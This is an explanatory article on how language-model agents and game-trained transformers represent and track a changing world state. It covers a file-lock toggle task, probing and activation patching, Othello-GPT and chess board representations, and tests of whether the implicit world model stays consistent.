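# How language-model agents track the state of a changing world over long tasks

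## What does it mean for an agent to track the state of the world?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing a command, reading the result and issuing the next command, sometimes for hundreds of steps. These agents edit code, book travel, play games and operate computers. Their commands change the files, bookings or board positions that later commands depend on, and people and other programs change them too. State tracking means working out the current situation from the starting situation and the changes since.

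One example is a small file-system task that Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built in *Computation, Not Memory* to test how an agent's actions depend on the reasoning it writes. The task has three log files (alpha.log, beta.log and gamma.log) and report.txt. Each file is in either /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has at most eight turns, with one command per turn. It must move every unlocked log file to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. The opening message gives the starting state of every lock. Following commands two, four and six, a background job picks one file at random and toggles its lock, which locks an unlocked file and unlocks a locked one. A notice then names the file but doesn't say whether it is now locked.

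In one episode alpha.log started unlocked and the other three files started locked. The notices then named gamma.log, beta.log, and beta.log again. The locks follow by hand:

| Point in the episode | alpha.log | beta.log | gamma.log | report.txt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening message | unlocked | locked | locked | locked |
| After the notice about gamma.log | unlocked | locked | unlocked | locked |
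| After the first notice about beta.log | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked | locked |
| After the second notice about beta.log | unlocked | locked | unlocked | locked |

The agent could safely move beta.log only between the two notices about it, and it moved the file then. It also spent three of its eight turns on a command that reports a file's lock status. Each result matched the table, so the history already contained the information. The third check was on a file already in the archive.

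In the table, whether the file is locked depends on its state when the history last established it and the number of toggles since. An even number of toggles leaves the lock as it was, and an odd number reverses it. The agent's own lock and unlock commands restart the count, because each sets the lock's state regardless of what came before.

The state is the set of facts about the world that matter for the next step. Here, these are the values of the four locks, the location of each file, and the folder the agent is in. File sizes are not part of the state, but they would be if the task were to archive the largest file first. An update is any event that changes the state, whether or not the agent caused it. An observation is what the agent gets to read after a command, and observations vary widely in how much they reveal. The checking command returns a lock's value, a toggle notice reports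 an update but not its result, and the reply to a lock command is just "ok". The history is the text of past observations, actions and notes available to the agent when it chooses its next command.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, informally define a state-tracking problem as one in which a text gives a sequence of updates and the solver must determine the state after applying them in order. A single lock is the easy case, equivalent to their example of a light switch. If each flip counts as 1 and each non-action as 0, an odd total means the switch has changed from its starting position. The order of the flips doesn't matter, but order does matter in another of their examples, which involves swapping balls. If balls 1 and 3 are swapped, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, ball 5 ends up where ball 1 began. If the first two swaps happen in the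 opposite order, ball 5 ends up where ball 3 began.

Remembering events is therefore different from knowing the state they produce. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) write the update at step $t$ as $a_t$ and the state as the combined result of all updates so far, $s_t = a_0a_1\cdots a_t$. The text contains the updates but in general not the state, so someone could recite every notice in the file task word for word and still not know whether beta.log is locked. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in the way agents usually manage long tasks. Many systems store, compress or rearrange the record of what happened and give the model the result, which is not guaranteed to contain a coherent estimate of the present.

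Even a complete history sometimes doesn't determine the state. Suppose a notice reported that the job had toggled one of the four files at random, but didn't name the file. An agent that last saw beta.log locked could conclude only that there was a three in four chance it was still locked. A belief state is an estimate of this kind that gives a probability for each possible state of the world, based on everything observed so far. If the agent now checks beta.log and finds it locked, the chance that the job toggled gamma.log rises from one in four to one in three. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) makes the general point that the latest observation is not enough to determine the state, so the best action has to be chosen using the full history or a belief state that can stand in for it. Language-model agents seldom hold an explicit table of probabilities. The agent that Luo and colleagues built writes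 its estimate as structured text that lists objects, their conditions and their relations, with a level of confidence for each condition and relation.

### How a transformer reads a history

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes them for non-specialists. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers add information from earlier tokens to each token's list. The layers between them process each list separately, combining the information in it with associations learned in training. Every layer adds its result to the list, so information from earlier layers can reach the last one. The numbers computed at each token and layer are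 the model's activations. The model uses the activations at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

In attention, the network computes a query for the current token, which in effect describes the information that would be useful there, and a key for each earlier token, which describes the information that token offers. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's information attention passes to the current one. When the model reads the second notice about beta.log, attention could in principle retrieve both the opening value and the earlier notice. We need experiments to determine whether a trained model does this and combines the two correctly.

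Tracking is limited by the fact that attention at any given layer can draw only on what earlier tokens have computed up to the same depth. If the network reaches a conclusion near its top layer at one token, the lower layers at the next token can't use it. When the network keeps a running tally and updates it one event at a time, each event uses up a layer, and the number of layers is fixed. Writing the tally down avoids this limit because the written text goes back in at the first layer.

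After the model replies, the next command starts with a new request. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, a guide to the company's coding agent, the model retains nothing between requests, so the program resends the standing instructions, the project's context, and every earlier message and tool result along with the new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes requests to its models as "independent and stateless". OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

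Reprocessing a long history for every command would be slow and costly, so providers temporarily save intermediate results for the text the model has read and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. If any of that text changes, the server must recompute everything from the change onward. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives lifetimes of five minutes or one hour for these saved results, after which the company deletes them. The model can recompute all of them from the same text.

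So the model loses whatever the agent program leaves out of the text. Programs often leave things out, sometimes to fit the context window, the maximum number of tokens in a single request, and sometimes by design. For example, the standard chat format of Qwen3, the family of open models that Mouseli and Moayedi used, drops the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn and keeps only its replies. A few research systems carry numbers forward instead of text. *LAMB* (2026) replaces the earlier history with a learned belief of fixed size, made of vectors that the system updates after every action and observation.

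### Where the state can be

The current lock state of beta.log might be in any of four places: the network's activations, the history, written reasoning, or a note. The network may have worked it out in its activations while reading, where nobody can see it without special tools. The history only implies it, so the evidence there still has to be combined. Written reasoning or a note can state it directly, as in "beta.log is unlocked", which the model can later look up with almost no computation. But the sentence does not change when the lock does, so it is wrong after the next toggle.

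The lock is part of the world outside the agent. The file system always has the current value, and the agent can read it, though doing so uses one turn in eight. What it reads can also go out of date, but it can always check again. Not every task allows this, since a model that receives only a list of the moves in a board game cannot check the board.

This makes success on a task poor evidence of tracking. An agent that checks each file just before moving it can do well without combining two events. Even a perfect score from a system that cannot check anything does not settle whether it tracks state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a giant table of move sequences, and that it would be odd to say such a program had a model of the game.

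A world model, in the broad sense, is whatever inside a system represents the state of the world and the rules by which it changes. In the file task, it would represent both the fact that beta.log is locked and the rule that a toggle reverses a lock. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) made the term influential in modern AI. They trained a large network to build a compressed picture of a game-like environment and a small controller to act with the network's help. They emphasized prediction, and a survey also titled *World Models* (2026) still defines the term as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use a weaker definition, under which a network has a world model if it represents the current state, even if it cannot simulate what an action would do.

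Researchers have a strict standard for saying that a network represents the state of the world. A simple function must be able to recover the state from the network's activations, and the finding must not be trivial. If the lock on beta.log is recorded in the last line of the history, an equally simple function could read it from the raw text, and the network need not have computed anything. If the network's task is to output the lock, finding it in the activations would be no surprise. Researchers also ask whether the representation affects what the network does. They use two main tools to answer these questions, and the tools establish different things.

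### Probes and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations. To build one for beta.log, they run the model on many histories, save the activations at some layer, and label each set "locked" or "unlocked" according to the true state. They train the probe on some of these examples and test it on others. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and uses the sign of the total to choose the label.

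Suppose a network had only three activations at its last token, and training gave the probe the weights 1, −2 and 0 and the constant 0.5. A history that leaves beta.log locked might produce the activations 3, 1 and 4. The total is then 3 − 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so the probe outputs "locked". Another history might produce 1, 2 and 4. The total is then 1 − 4 + 0 + 0.5 = −2.5, so the probe outputs "unlocked". If the probe is also right on new histories, the activations contain information about whether the file is locked.

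Suppose the rest of the network computes the next command from the third activation alone. The probe would do just as well, but the lock would have no influence on the agent's actions. Real networks have thousands of activations at each layer, which gives a probe many chances to find a pattern that the network doesn't use. This can happen when activations hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). When a probe fails, the information may be absent or merely in a form too complicated for that probe. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), concludes that probing is useful mainly to researchers who already have an idea of which properties matter, and that finding out which ones a model uses may take experiments that intervene on the model.

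Patching is such an experiment. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing what happens to the output. In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces the activations at one layer and one token with those saved from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the output shifts towards "Paris", those activations carried information that can decide the answer.

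For the file task, Mouseli and Moayedi used pairs of histories that differ only in the opening lock of one file. They ran the model on the unlocked version, inserted activations from the locked version, and measured how far some output $x$ moved:

$$R = \frac{x_{\text{patched}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}{x_{\text{locked}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}$$

The output can be the log-probability of the command that moves the file, which is closer to zero when the command is more likely. If it is −1 in the unlocked version, −5 in the locked version and −4 after the patch, then $R$ = (−4 + 1)/(−5 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch has reproduced three quarters of the difference between the two histories. An $R$ of 0 would mean the patch had no effect on the output.

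A high value shows that the output depends on something at that place in the network, but does not by itself show that it depends on the current state. If a toggle follows the opening message, two histories that start with opposite lock states also end with opposite lock states, so the command may depend on either the old value or the current one. The direction of the effect distinguishes the two. If the model is more likely to move the file when it is now locked, it is relying on the old value, because the file was unlocked before the toggle.

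Low values also call for caution, because the information may be somewhere else, or in several places at once, so that replacing it in one place has little effect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses the case of several places mathematically, using idealised networks in which they jointly influence an output. For the simplest type of connection between them, patching one place at a time cannot detect 30 percent of the dimensions of the paper's class of interactions when there are two places, and 71.4 percent when there are five.

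## Do models trained only on game moves represent the board?

Board games are useful for studying state tracking because researchers know the true state after every move and can keep it out of the text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves, then looked for a representation of the board in its activations. Much of the later work on state inside language models builds on it.

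In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All discs trapped this way, in any direction, flip to the player's colour.

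The text of an Othello game lists only the square where each disc is placed. Letters stand for rows, from the top, and numbers for columns. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. If Black opens at C5, D5 turns black because it lies between black discs at C5 and E5. If White replies at C6, D5 turns white again because it lies on a diagonal between white discs at C6 and E4. If White replies at C4 instead, D4 turns white and D5 stays black. D5 never appears in the text, because the four central squares are occupied from the start.

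An agent could follow one lock in the file task by counting the toggle notices that named its file. Othello is harder to track because a move doesn't name the discs it flips. Which discs flip depends on the colours of other discs at that moment, and those colours depend on earlier flips.

### Finding the board and editing it

Othello-GPT has eight layers, each with an attention step and a processing step, and 512 activations per token at each layer. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 human games, holding back the rest for testing. They gave the network no rules and no board. Each square was an arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that C4 is below B4. On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 percent for the version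 trained on human games, and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

Memory alone can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another version on 20 million games that never opened with C5, so the training data excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent, though a table of memorised games would have no entries for the missing quarter.

They then trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20 percent. Non-linear probes, which compute many weighted sums, set the negative ones to zero and combine the rest, did much better. At the seventh layer, their error was 1.7 percent on the trained network and 26.2 percent on an untrained one. Even an untrained network preserves some trace of which moves occurred, and a flexible probe might work out the board from that trace.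 But if the probes had been doing this, they should have done about as well on the untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. Training a probe means holding the activations fixed and adjusting the probe's weights. They did the reverse, holding the probe fixed and adjusting the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe gave a different reading for one chosen square:

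$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They repeated the edit at several successive layers because, when they edited only one, later layers partly restored the old board from information the edit had not changed.

The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues counted an error for each illegal move among the network's top predictions and each legal move missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edits to its activations and 2.68 without them. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have learned how to respond to those boards as wholes, so it was probably combining information about separate squares.

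### Why "mine or yours" worked

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes could recover the board from the same network if they classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy. Linear probes for black, white and empty had reached only about 75 percent, roughly the score of a probe that identifies every empty square and assigns colours to the rest at random. That earlier failure had suggested that the network stored the board nonlinearly.

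A small example shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The four cases are:

| Player to move | Disc | $m$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | white | −1 | +1 |
| White | white | +1 | −1 |
| White | black | −1 | −1 |

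The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign. Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$ as separate numbers. A linear probe for colour needs weights $a$ and $b$ and a constant $d$ that make $am + bt + d$ positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require $a + b + d > 0$ and $-a - b + d > 0$, which add up to $2d > 0$. The two white rows require $-a + b + d < 0$ and $a - b + d < 0$, which add up to $2d < 0$. No value of $d$ satisfies both. A probe for "mine" only has to read $m$.

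A non-linear probe can combine the two numbers. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) reports Nanda's guess that the original probes did this. "Mine" and "yours" are useful terms for the network because it predicts moves for both players in turn, and in these terms the rule for a legal move is the same for both. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the attention layers that attend only to every second move, and so to the moves of one player.

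The discovery made editing much easier. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

Suppose a network had three activations, and the probe for a square output "mine" whenever the second was positive. If the activations were 2, −1 and 4, adding three times the direction (0, 1, 0) would change them to 2, 2 and 4, and the probe would output "mine". In Othello-GPT, each direction involves all 512 activations. A single addition of this kind left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the step-by-step method.

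The network holds no second linear copy of the board at its sixth layer. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested for one by deleting the directions that their probes used and training new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, which is chance with three options.

### Smaller networks, larger ones, and chess

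Probes can read the board from a network's activations even when that information doesn't influence its moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with between one and eight layers. Even the smallest predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from a single layer. But when they edited the board representation in one-layer networks, the predicted moves didn't change to match. Only the final output step comes after that layer, so the network has little opportunity to work out legal moves from the board. Edits to four-layer networks worked about as well as edits to eight-layer ones.

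In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. At the last two layers they had no effect on the next move, although the probes there were close to their highest accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has already used the board by then.

Random Othello games differ from the games people play, and Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games, written in ordinary game notation and read one character at a time. The larger network, which had 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. In a sample of 100 games it played, every game had diverged from all the training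 games by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't reciting games it had memorized.

Linear probes on Karvonen's larger network correctly identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, including the type of piece, compared with 74.7 percent for an untrained network. The probes again labeled pieces as "mine" or "yours". For the editing test, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. Without the edit, only 40.5 percent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92 percent. It also blurred the positions of other pawns, so it was less precise than in Othello. Further tests are needed to establish whether chess networks consistently depend on such boards.

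A network trained on human games can also improve its predictions by tracking the players' skill, because strong and weak players choose different moves. Karvonen found that a linear probe could distinguish games by weak players from games by strong ones with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction to the larger network's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The network had been playing below its ability, perhaps because the random opening resembled beginners' play.

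The networks described so far are tiny compared with general language models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time. Prior training on ordinary language did not consistently help and often made the results worse. Even with all the data, between 2.8 and 6.2 percent of the models' answers were wrong when they had to produce two moves in a row.

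Yuan and Søgaard regard their results as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. They learned a transformation that maps one model's activations onto another's, and the mapped activations were often very similar to the other model's, with scores of up to 97 percent. But two models could resemble each other because both record how far the game has gone or which squares players have used. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves between 27 and 38 percent of the time, so what they shared was not an accurate board. The study shows that larger models can learn the game, but the evidence for an internal board still comes from probes and edits.

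### How the network computes the board

The obvious way to follow a game is to keep a board and, after each move, work out which discs the move flips and flip them. Nanda and colleagues found what looks like part of this procedure in the model. A linear probe could identify the discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of them shifted the model's predictions towards those for a board on which that disc had not been flipped.

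Yet a transformer can't carry out this procedure one move at a time, because each update would use a layer, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers for the 60 moves of a full game.

Finding the empty squares doesn't require such a chain of updates, because a square outside the centre is empty until its token appears in the text. After the first attention step, Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy. Determining which player owns an occupied square is harder. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that the network does this with many local rules, each covering a small part of the board and often but not always right.

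Neurons, which are units in the processing step of each layer, carry out the rules. A neuron computes a weighted sum of a token's activations and, if the sum is high enough, adds a fixed pattern of numbers to them. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a research note that accompanies the post, traces one neuron in the second layer. If the opponent has just played A4, on the top edge, and the two squares below it are occupied, the neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". An attention step in the first layer carries forward a signal from the B4 token, which indicates that B4 is occupied. If that token hasn't appeared yet, another neuron blocks the rule.

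This is a good guess because a disc at A4 often captures the discs below it, but it may instead capture discs along the row or a diagonal. In the 50 games examined, the neuron correctly stayed inactive in six where B4 or C4 was empty. In another seven, it was active although at least one of those two squares belonged to the player about to move. Other rules outweighed this one each time, and the network represented the correct owner by the fifth layer at the latest. Even in the game where the note first identifies the rule, the rule accounts for only 20 to 25 percent of the change in the reading for C4.

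Lin and colleagues also compared the probe readings across layers and found that those for individual squares fluctuated, as expected if many imperfect rules were adding up. They also found rules in the later step, where the network turns the board into moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of opposing discs and one of the player's own discs at the far end. Neurons in three of the later layers detected three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues called their work an interim report and did not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

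Singh and colleagues automated the search with decision trees. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests in sequence, such as whether a certain square is empty and whether its diagonal neighbour is the opponent's, and predicts a neuron's activation from the results. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced the activations of such neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still made mostly legal moves, but performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

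They also switched off the neurons for one line leading to a square. For squares outside the centre of the board, the probability of playing there fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 8 percent of those where a different line did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them.

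These trees better explain how the network chooses moves than how it constructs the board. They take the true board as input, so they can't show how the network arrived at it, and they fit best in the sixth and seventh layers, after the network has mostly constructed the board. Singh and colleagues also note that *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. Their own method would miss such circuits. The evidence that the network constructs the board using a collection of local rules is suggestive, but it rests on a few traced examples and the swings in the probe readings.

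The network doesn't always need its representation of the board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found that the network computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut can predict them well. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that both the shortcut and the board representation contribute.

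### Can a collection of local rules be a world model?

Skeptics can argue that a model of Othello should contain the game's rule, which is short and applies the same way everywhere on the board. Othello-GPT instead has separate neurons for the same pattern in different places, and what it learned about A4 does not carry over to A5. It has 25 million parameters but still predicts an illegal move about once in 10,000 attempts, while a short program would never do so. Lin and colleagues note that a network of the same size can learn chess, which has far more possible games, so this one had ample capacity to memorise shortcuts.

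Beckmann and Queloz discuss a further objection, that finding a board with a probe does not show that the model understands the board. A suitable classifier could also find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model, even if no variable in the model stands for a jet stream, but few people would conclude that the climate model understands jet streams.

The case for yes treats how a network computes the board as a separate question from whether it represents the board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives three conditions for representation drawn from mainstream philosophical theories. The activations must carry information about a feature, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. Othello-GPT meets all three. Probes recover the board from its activations, editing that board leads the model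 to produce moves that are legal on the edited board, and the rule about A4 sometimes assigns a disc to the wrong player until later layers correct it. The edits also answer the jet-stream objection, because they show that the rest of the network uses the computed board.

The local rules all contribute to the same set of directions, a few for each square, and later neurons get the board state from these directions. A table that matched move sequences to predictions would have no such shared record, so there would be no single place to change the owner of D5. It is also unclear whether the network could have done better than local rules. A comment on Lin and colleagues' post argues that a general component for calculating flips would need its own earlier results as input, which a transformer can't provide within one pass. The component would also have to repeat the same check all over the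 board.

The second answer is stronger if a world model only has to represent the current state, the definition Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use. If it must also contain the rules by which the state changes, there is much less evidence, since most of what researchers have found applies only to particular squares. The difference matters in practice because a network that adds up many imperfect rules should fail mainly in unusual positions, where the wrong rules happen to outweigh the right ones, so its average accuracy would reveal little about its accuracy there. Lin and colleagues proposed checking whether Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves follow this pattern.

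## Is the board inside such a model accurate enough to rely on?

A program can make legal moves almost every time without holding any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A move is legal unless its column is full, so the state is the number of discs in each column. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random can make an illegal move only when at least one column is full. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in $(1000/1001)^7$, or 99.3 percent, of all states.

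Legal next moves reveal so little about the board because very different positions can allow the same ones. Suppose each of seven columns can hold 1,000 discs. Column 1 has 998 discs in one position and 999 in another, and the other columns are empty. All seven columns are legal moves in both positions. The difference appears only when players try to add two more discs to column 1, which is legal from 998 but not from 999.

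Square-by-square accuracy can mislead as well. Karvonen's probes read 99.6 percent of chess squares correctly, which still leaves about one wrong square for every four boards. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, point out that a board with one king missing is more than 98 percent accurate but makes no sense as a position. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the moves of human chess games and asked it to write out the resulting board. To score a board, they estimated how often four random moves that were legal on it were also legal on the true board. The score fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50, while the model's chance of producing a legal next move stayed near one. Some of these failures may come from trouble with the notation rather than with following the game.

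### Two tests of consistency

Vafa and colleagues compare whole continuations instead of single moves. In their compression test, two histories reach the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In their distinction test, two histories reach different states, so the model should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that any two different states have a continuation that is valid from only one of them, though it may be long.

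Formally, let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from state $q$ in the true world $W$. Let $L^m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model $m$ accepts after history $s$, meaning that it gives every token in them a probability above some threshold, usually 1 percent. The model has recovered the world if, for every state $q$ and every history $s$ that leads to it,

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

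For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues take two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to the same state, sample 30 continuations from the model after $s_1$, and count a failure if the model rejects any of them after $s_2$.

For the distinction test, $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $B^W$ be the set of continuations that are legal from $q_1$ and become illegal from $q_2$ only at their last move. Let $B^m$ be the corresponding set according to the model. The test has two scores, in which $\setminus$ means "but not in":

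$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap (L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m|}$$

Recall is the share of true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are true. The random Connect-4 program accepts every continuation after every history, so it passes every compression test but has a recall of zero. A program that treated each history as a separate case could have high recall but fail the compression tests.

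### A street map learned from taxi rides

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They took real pickup and drop-off points and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each text gives the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination. The researchers trained networks on the shortest routes, on the shortest routes after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and on random walks.

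They also tested the networks with detours. At randomly chosen turns, they replaced the direction the network chose with another legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
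| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of points. But detours at 1 percent of turns cut its share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent, whereas a driver with a map would plan again from the new intersection.

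Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by each network's directions. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and invented a street only when no real one fitted. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random mistakes.

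A network can have a compression score of 0.50 with far less than half of its map wrong, because the test is very strict. If each of the 30 continuations had 40 turns, the network could fail on any of 1,200 turns, and independent errors on about one turn in 1,700 would be enough to halve the score. The same network scored 100 percent when the researchers checked continuations of only one turn. A later analysis of its activations, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan, in which intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar activations. The network may therefore have a good map but use it inconsistently.

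The two versions of Othello-GPT differed even more. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, 97 percent of the random-game model's games remained valid, compared with 5 percent of the championship model's. Random games and random walks probably help because they reach the same state by many routes. But these training sets were also far larger than the others, so the comparisons do not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

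General language models also gave inconsistent answers. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the answer, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, which tests whether a model accepts the same further statements after two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible. In one case, GPT-4 judged a statement to be consistent with only one of two such sets.

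### An opponent that plays only legal moves

Vafa and colleagues' scores depend on the probability at which a continuation counts as accepted. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid that choice by looking only at the move a model actually makes. Let $V(s)$ be the set of legal moves after history $s$, and $m(s)$ the model's move. They call a model sound if

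$$m(s) \in V(s)$$

for every legal history $s$ after which the game can continue. A sound model need not be able to produce every legal move, but a single illegal move after a legal history proves that a model is unsound.

To find such histories in chess, Balogh and Jelasity wrote an adversary that plays White against the model and makes only legal moves. For each move $a$ available to it, the adversary computes the model's probabilities for Black's reply. It then plays the move that makes some illegal reply $b$ as likely as possible:

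$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in V(s)} \; \max_{b \notin V(sa)} P(b \mid sa)$$

They tested 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. They used six training sets, three of random legal games and three of games by humans or chess programs. For each set, they trained one network to predict the next token and another to predict the probabilities of all legal options, then trained a second version of each network together with a probe for the board. Every test began with the first ten moves of a game from the network's training set, and they ran 1,000 tests per opponent.

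None of the networks was sound. The one trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86 percent of the time in new games of the same kind. It failed in 67.3 percent of games against an opponent that played random legal moves and in 97.2 percent against the adversary, but in only 17.2 percent when White played the legal move that the network considered most likely. Another 24 networks that used the more recent LLaMA design were even less sound.

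Failures here include both illegal moves and predictions that the game is over when it isn't. Balogh and Jelasity attribute 44.5 percentage points of the adversary's success to illegal moves and 50.2 to false endings. For random play, they attribute 9.3 points to illegal moves and 16.4 to false endings, which leaves most of the 67.3 percent unexplained. Games longer than 150 moves may account for much of the rest, because the training data contained none and many networks broke down abruptly at that length. If we count only the illegal moves they identified, the adversary was nearly five times as effective as random play.

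Training on all legal options helped the networks last longer. With 10 million random games, the average contest with the adversary lasted 81 moves instead of 51, but the adversary still succeeded 99.2 percent of the time.

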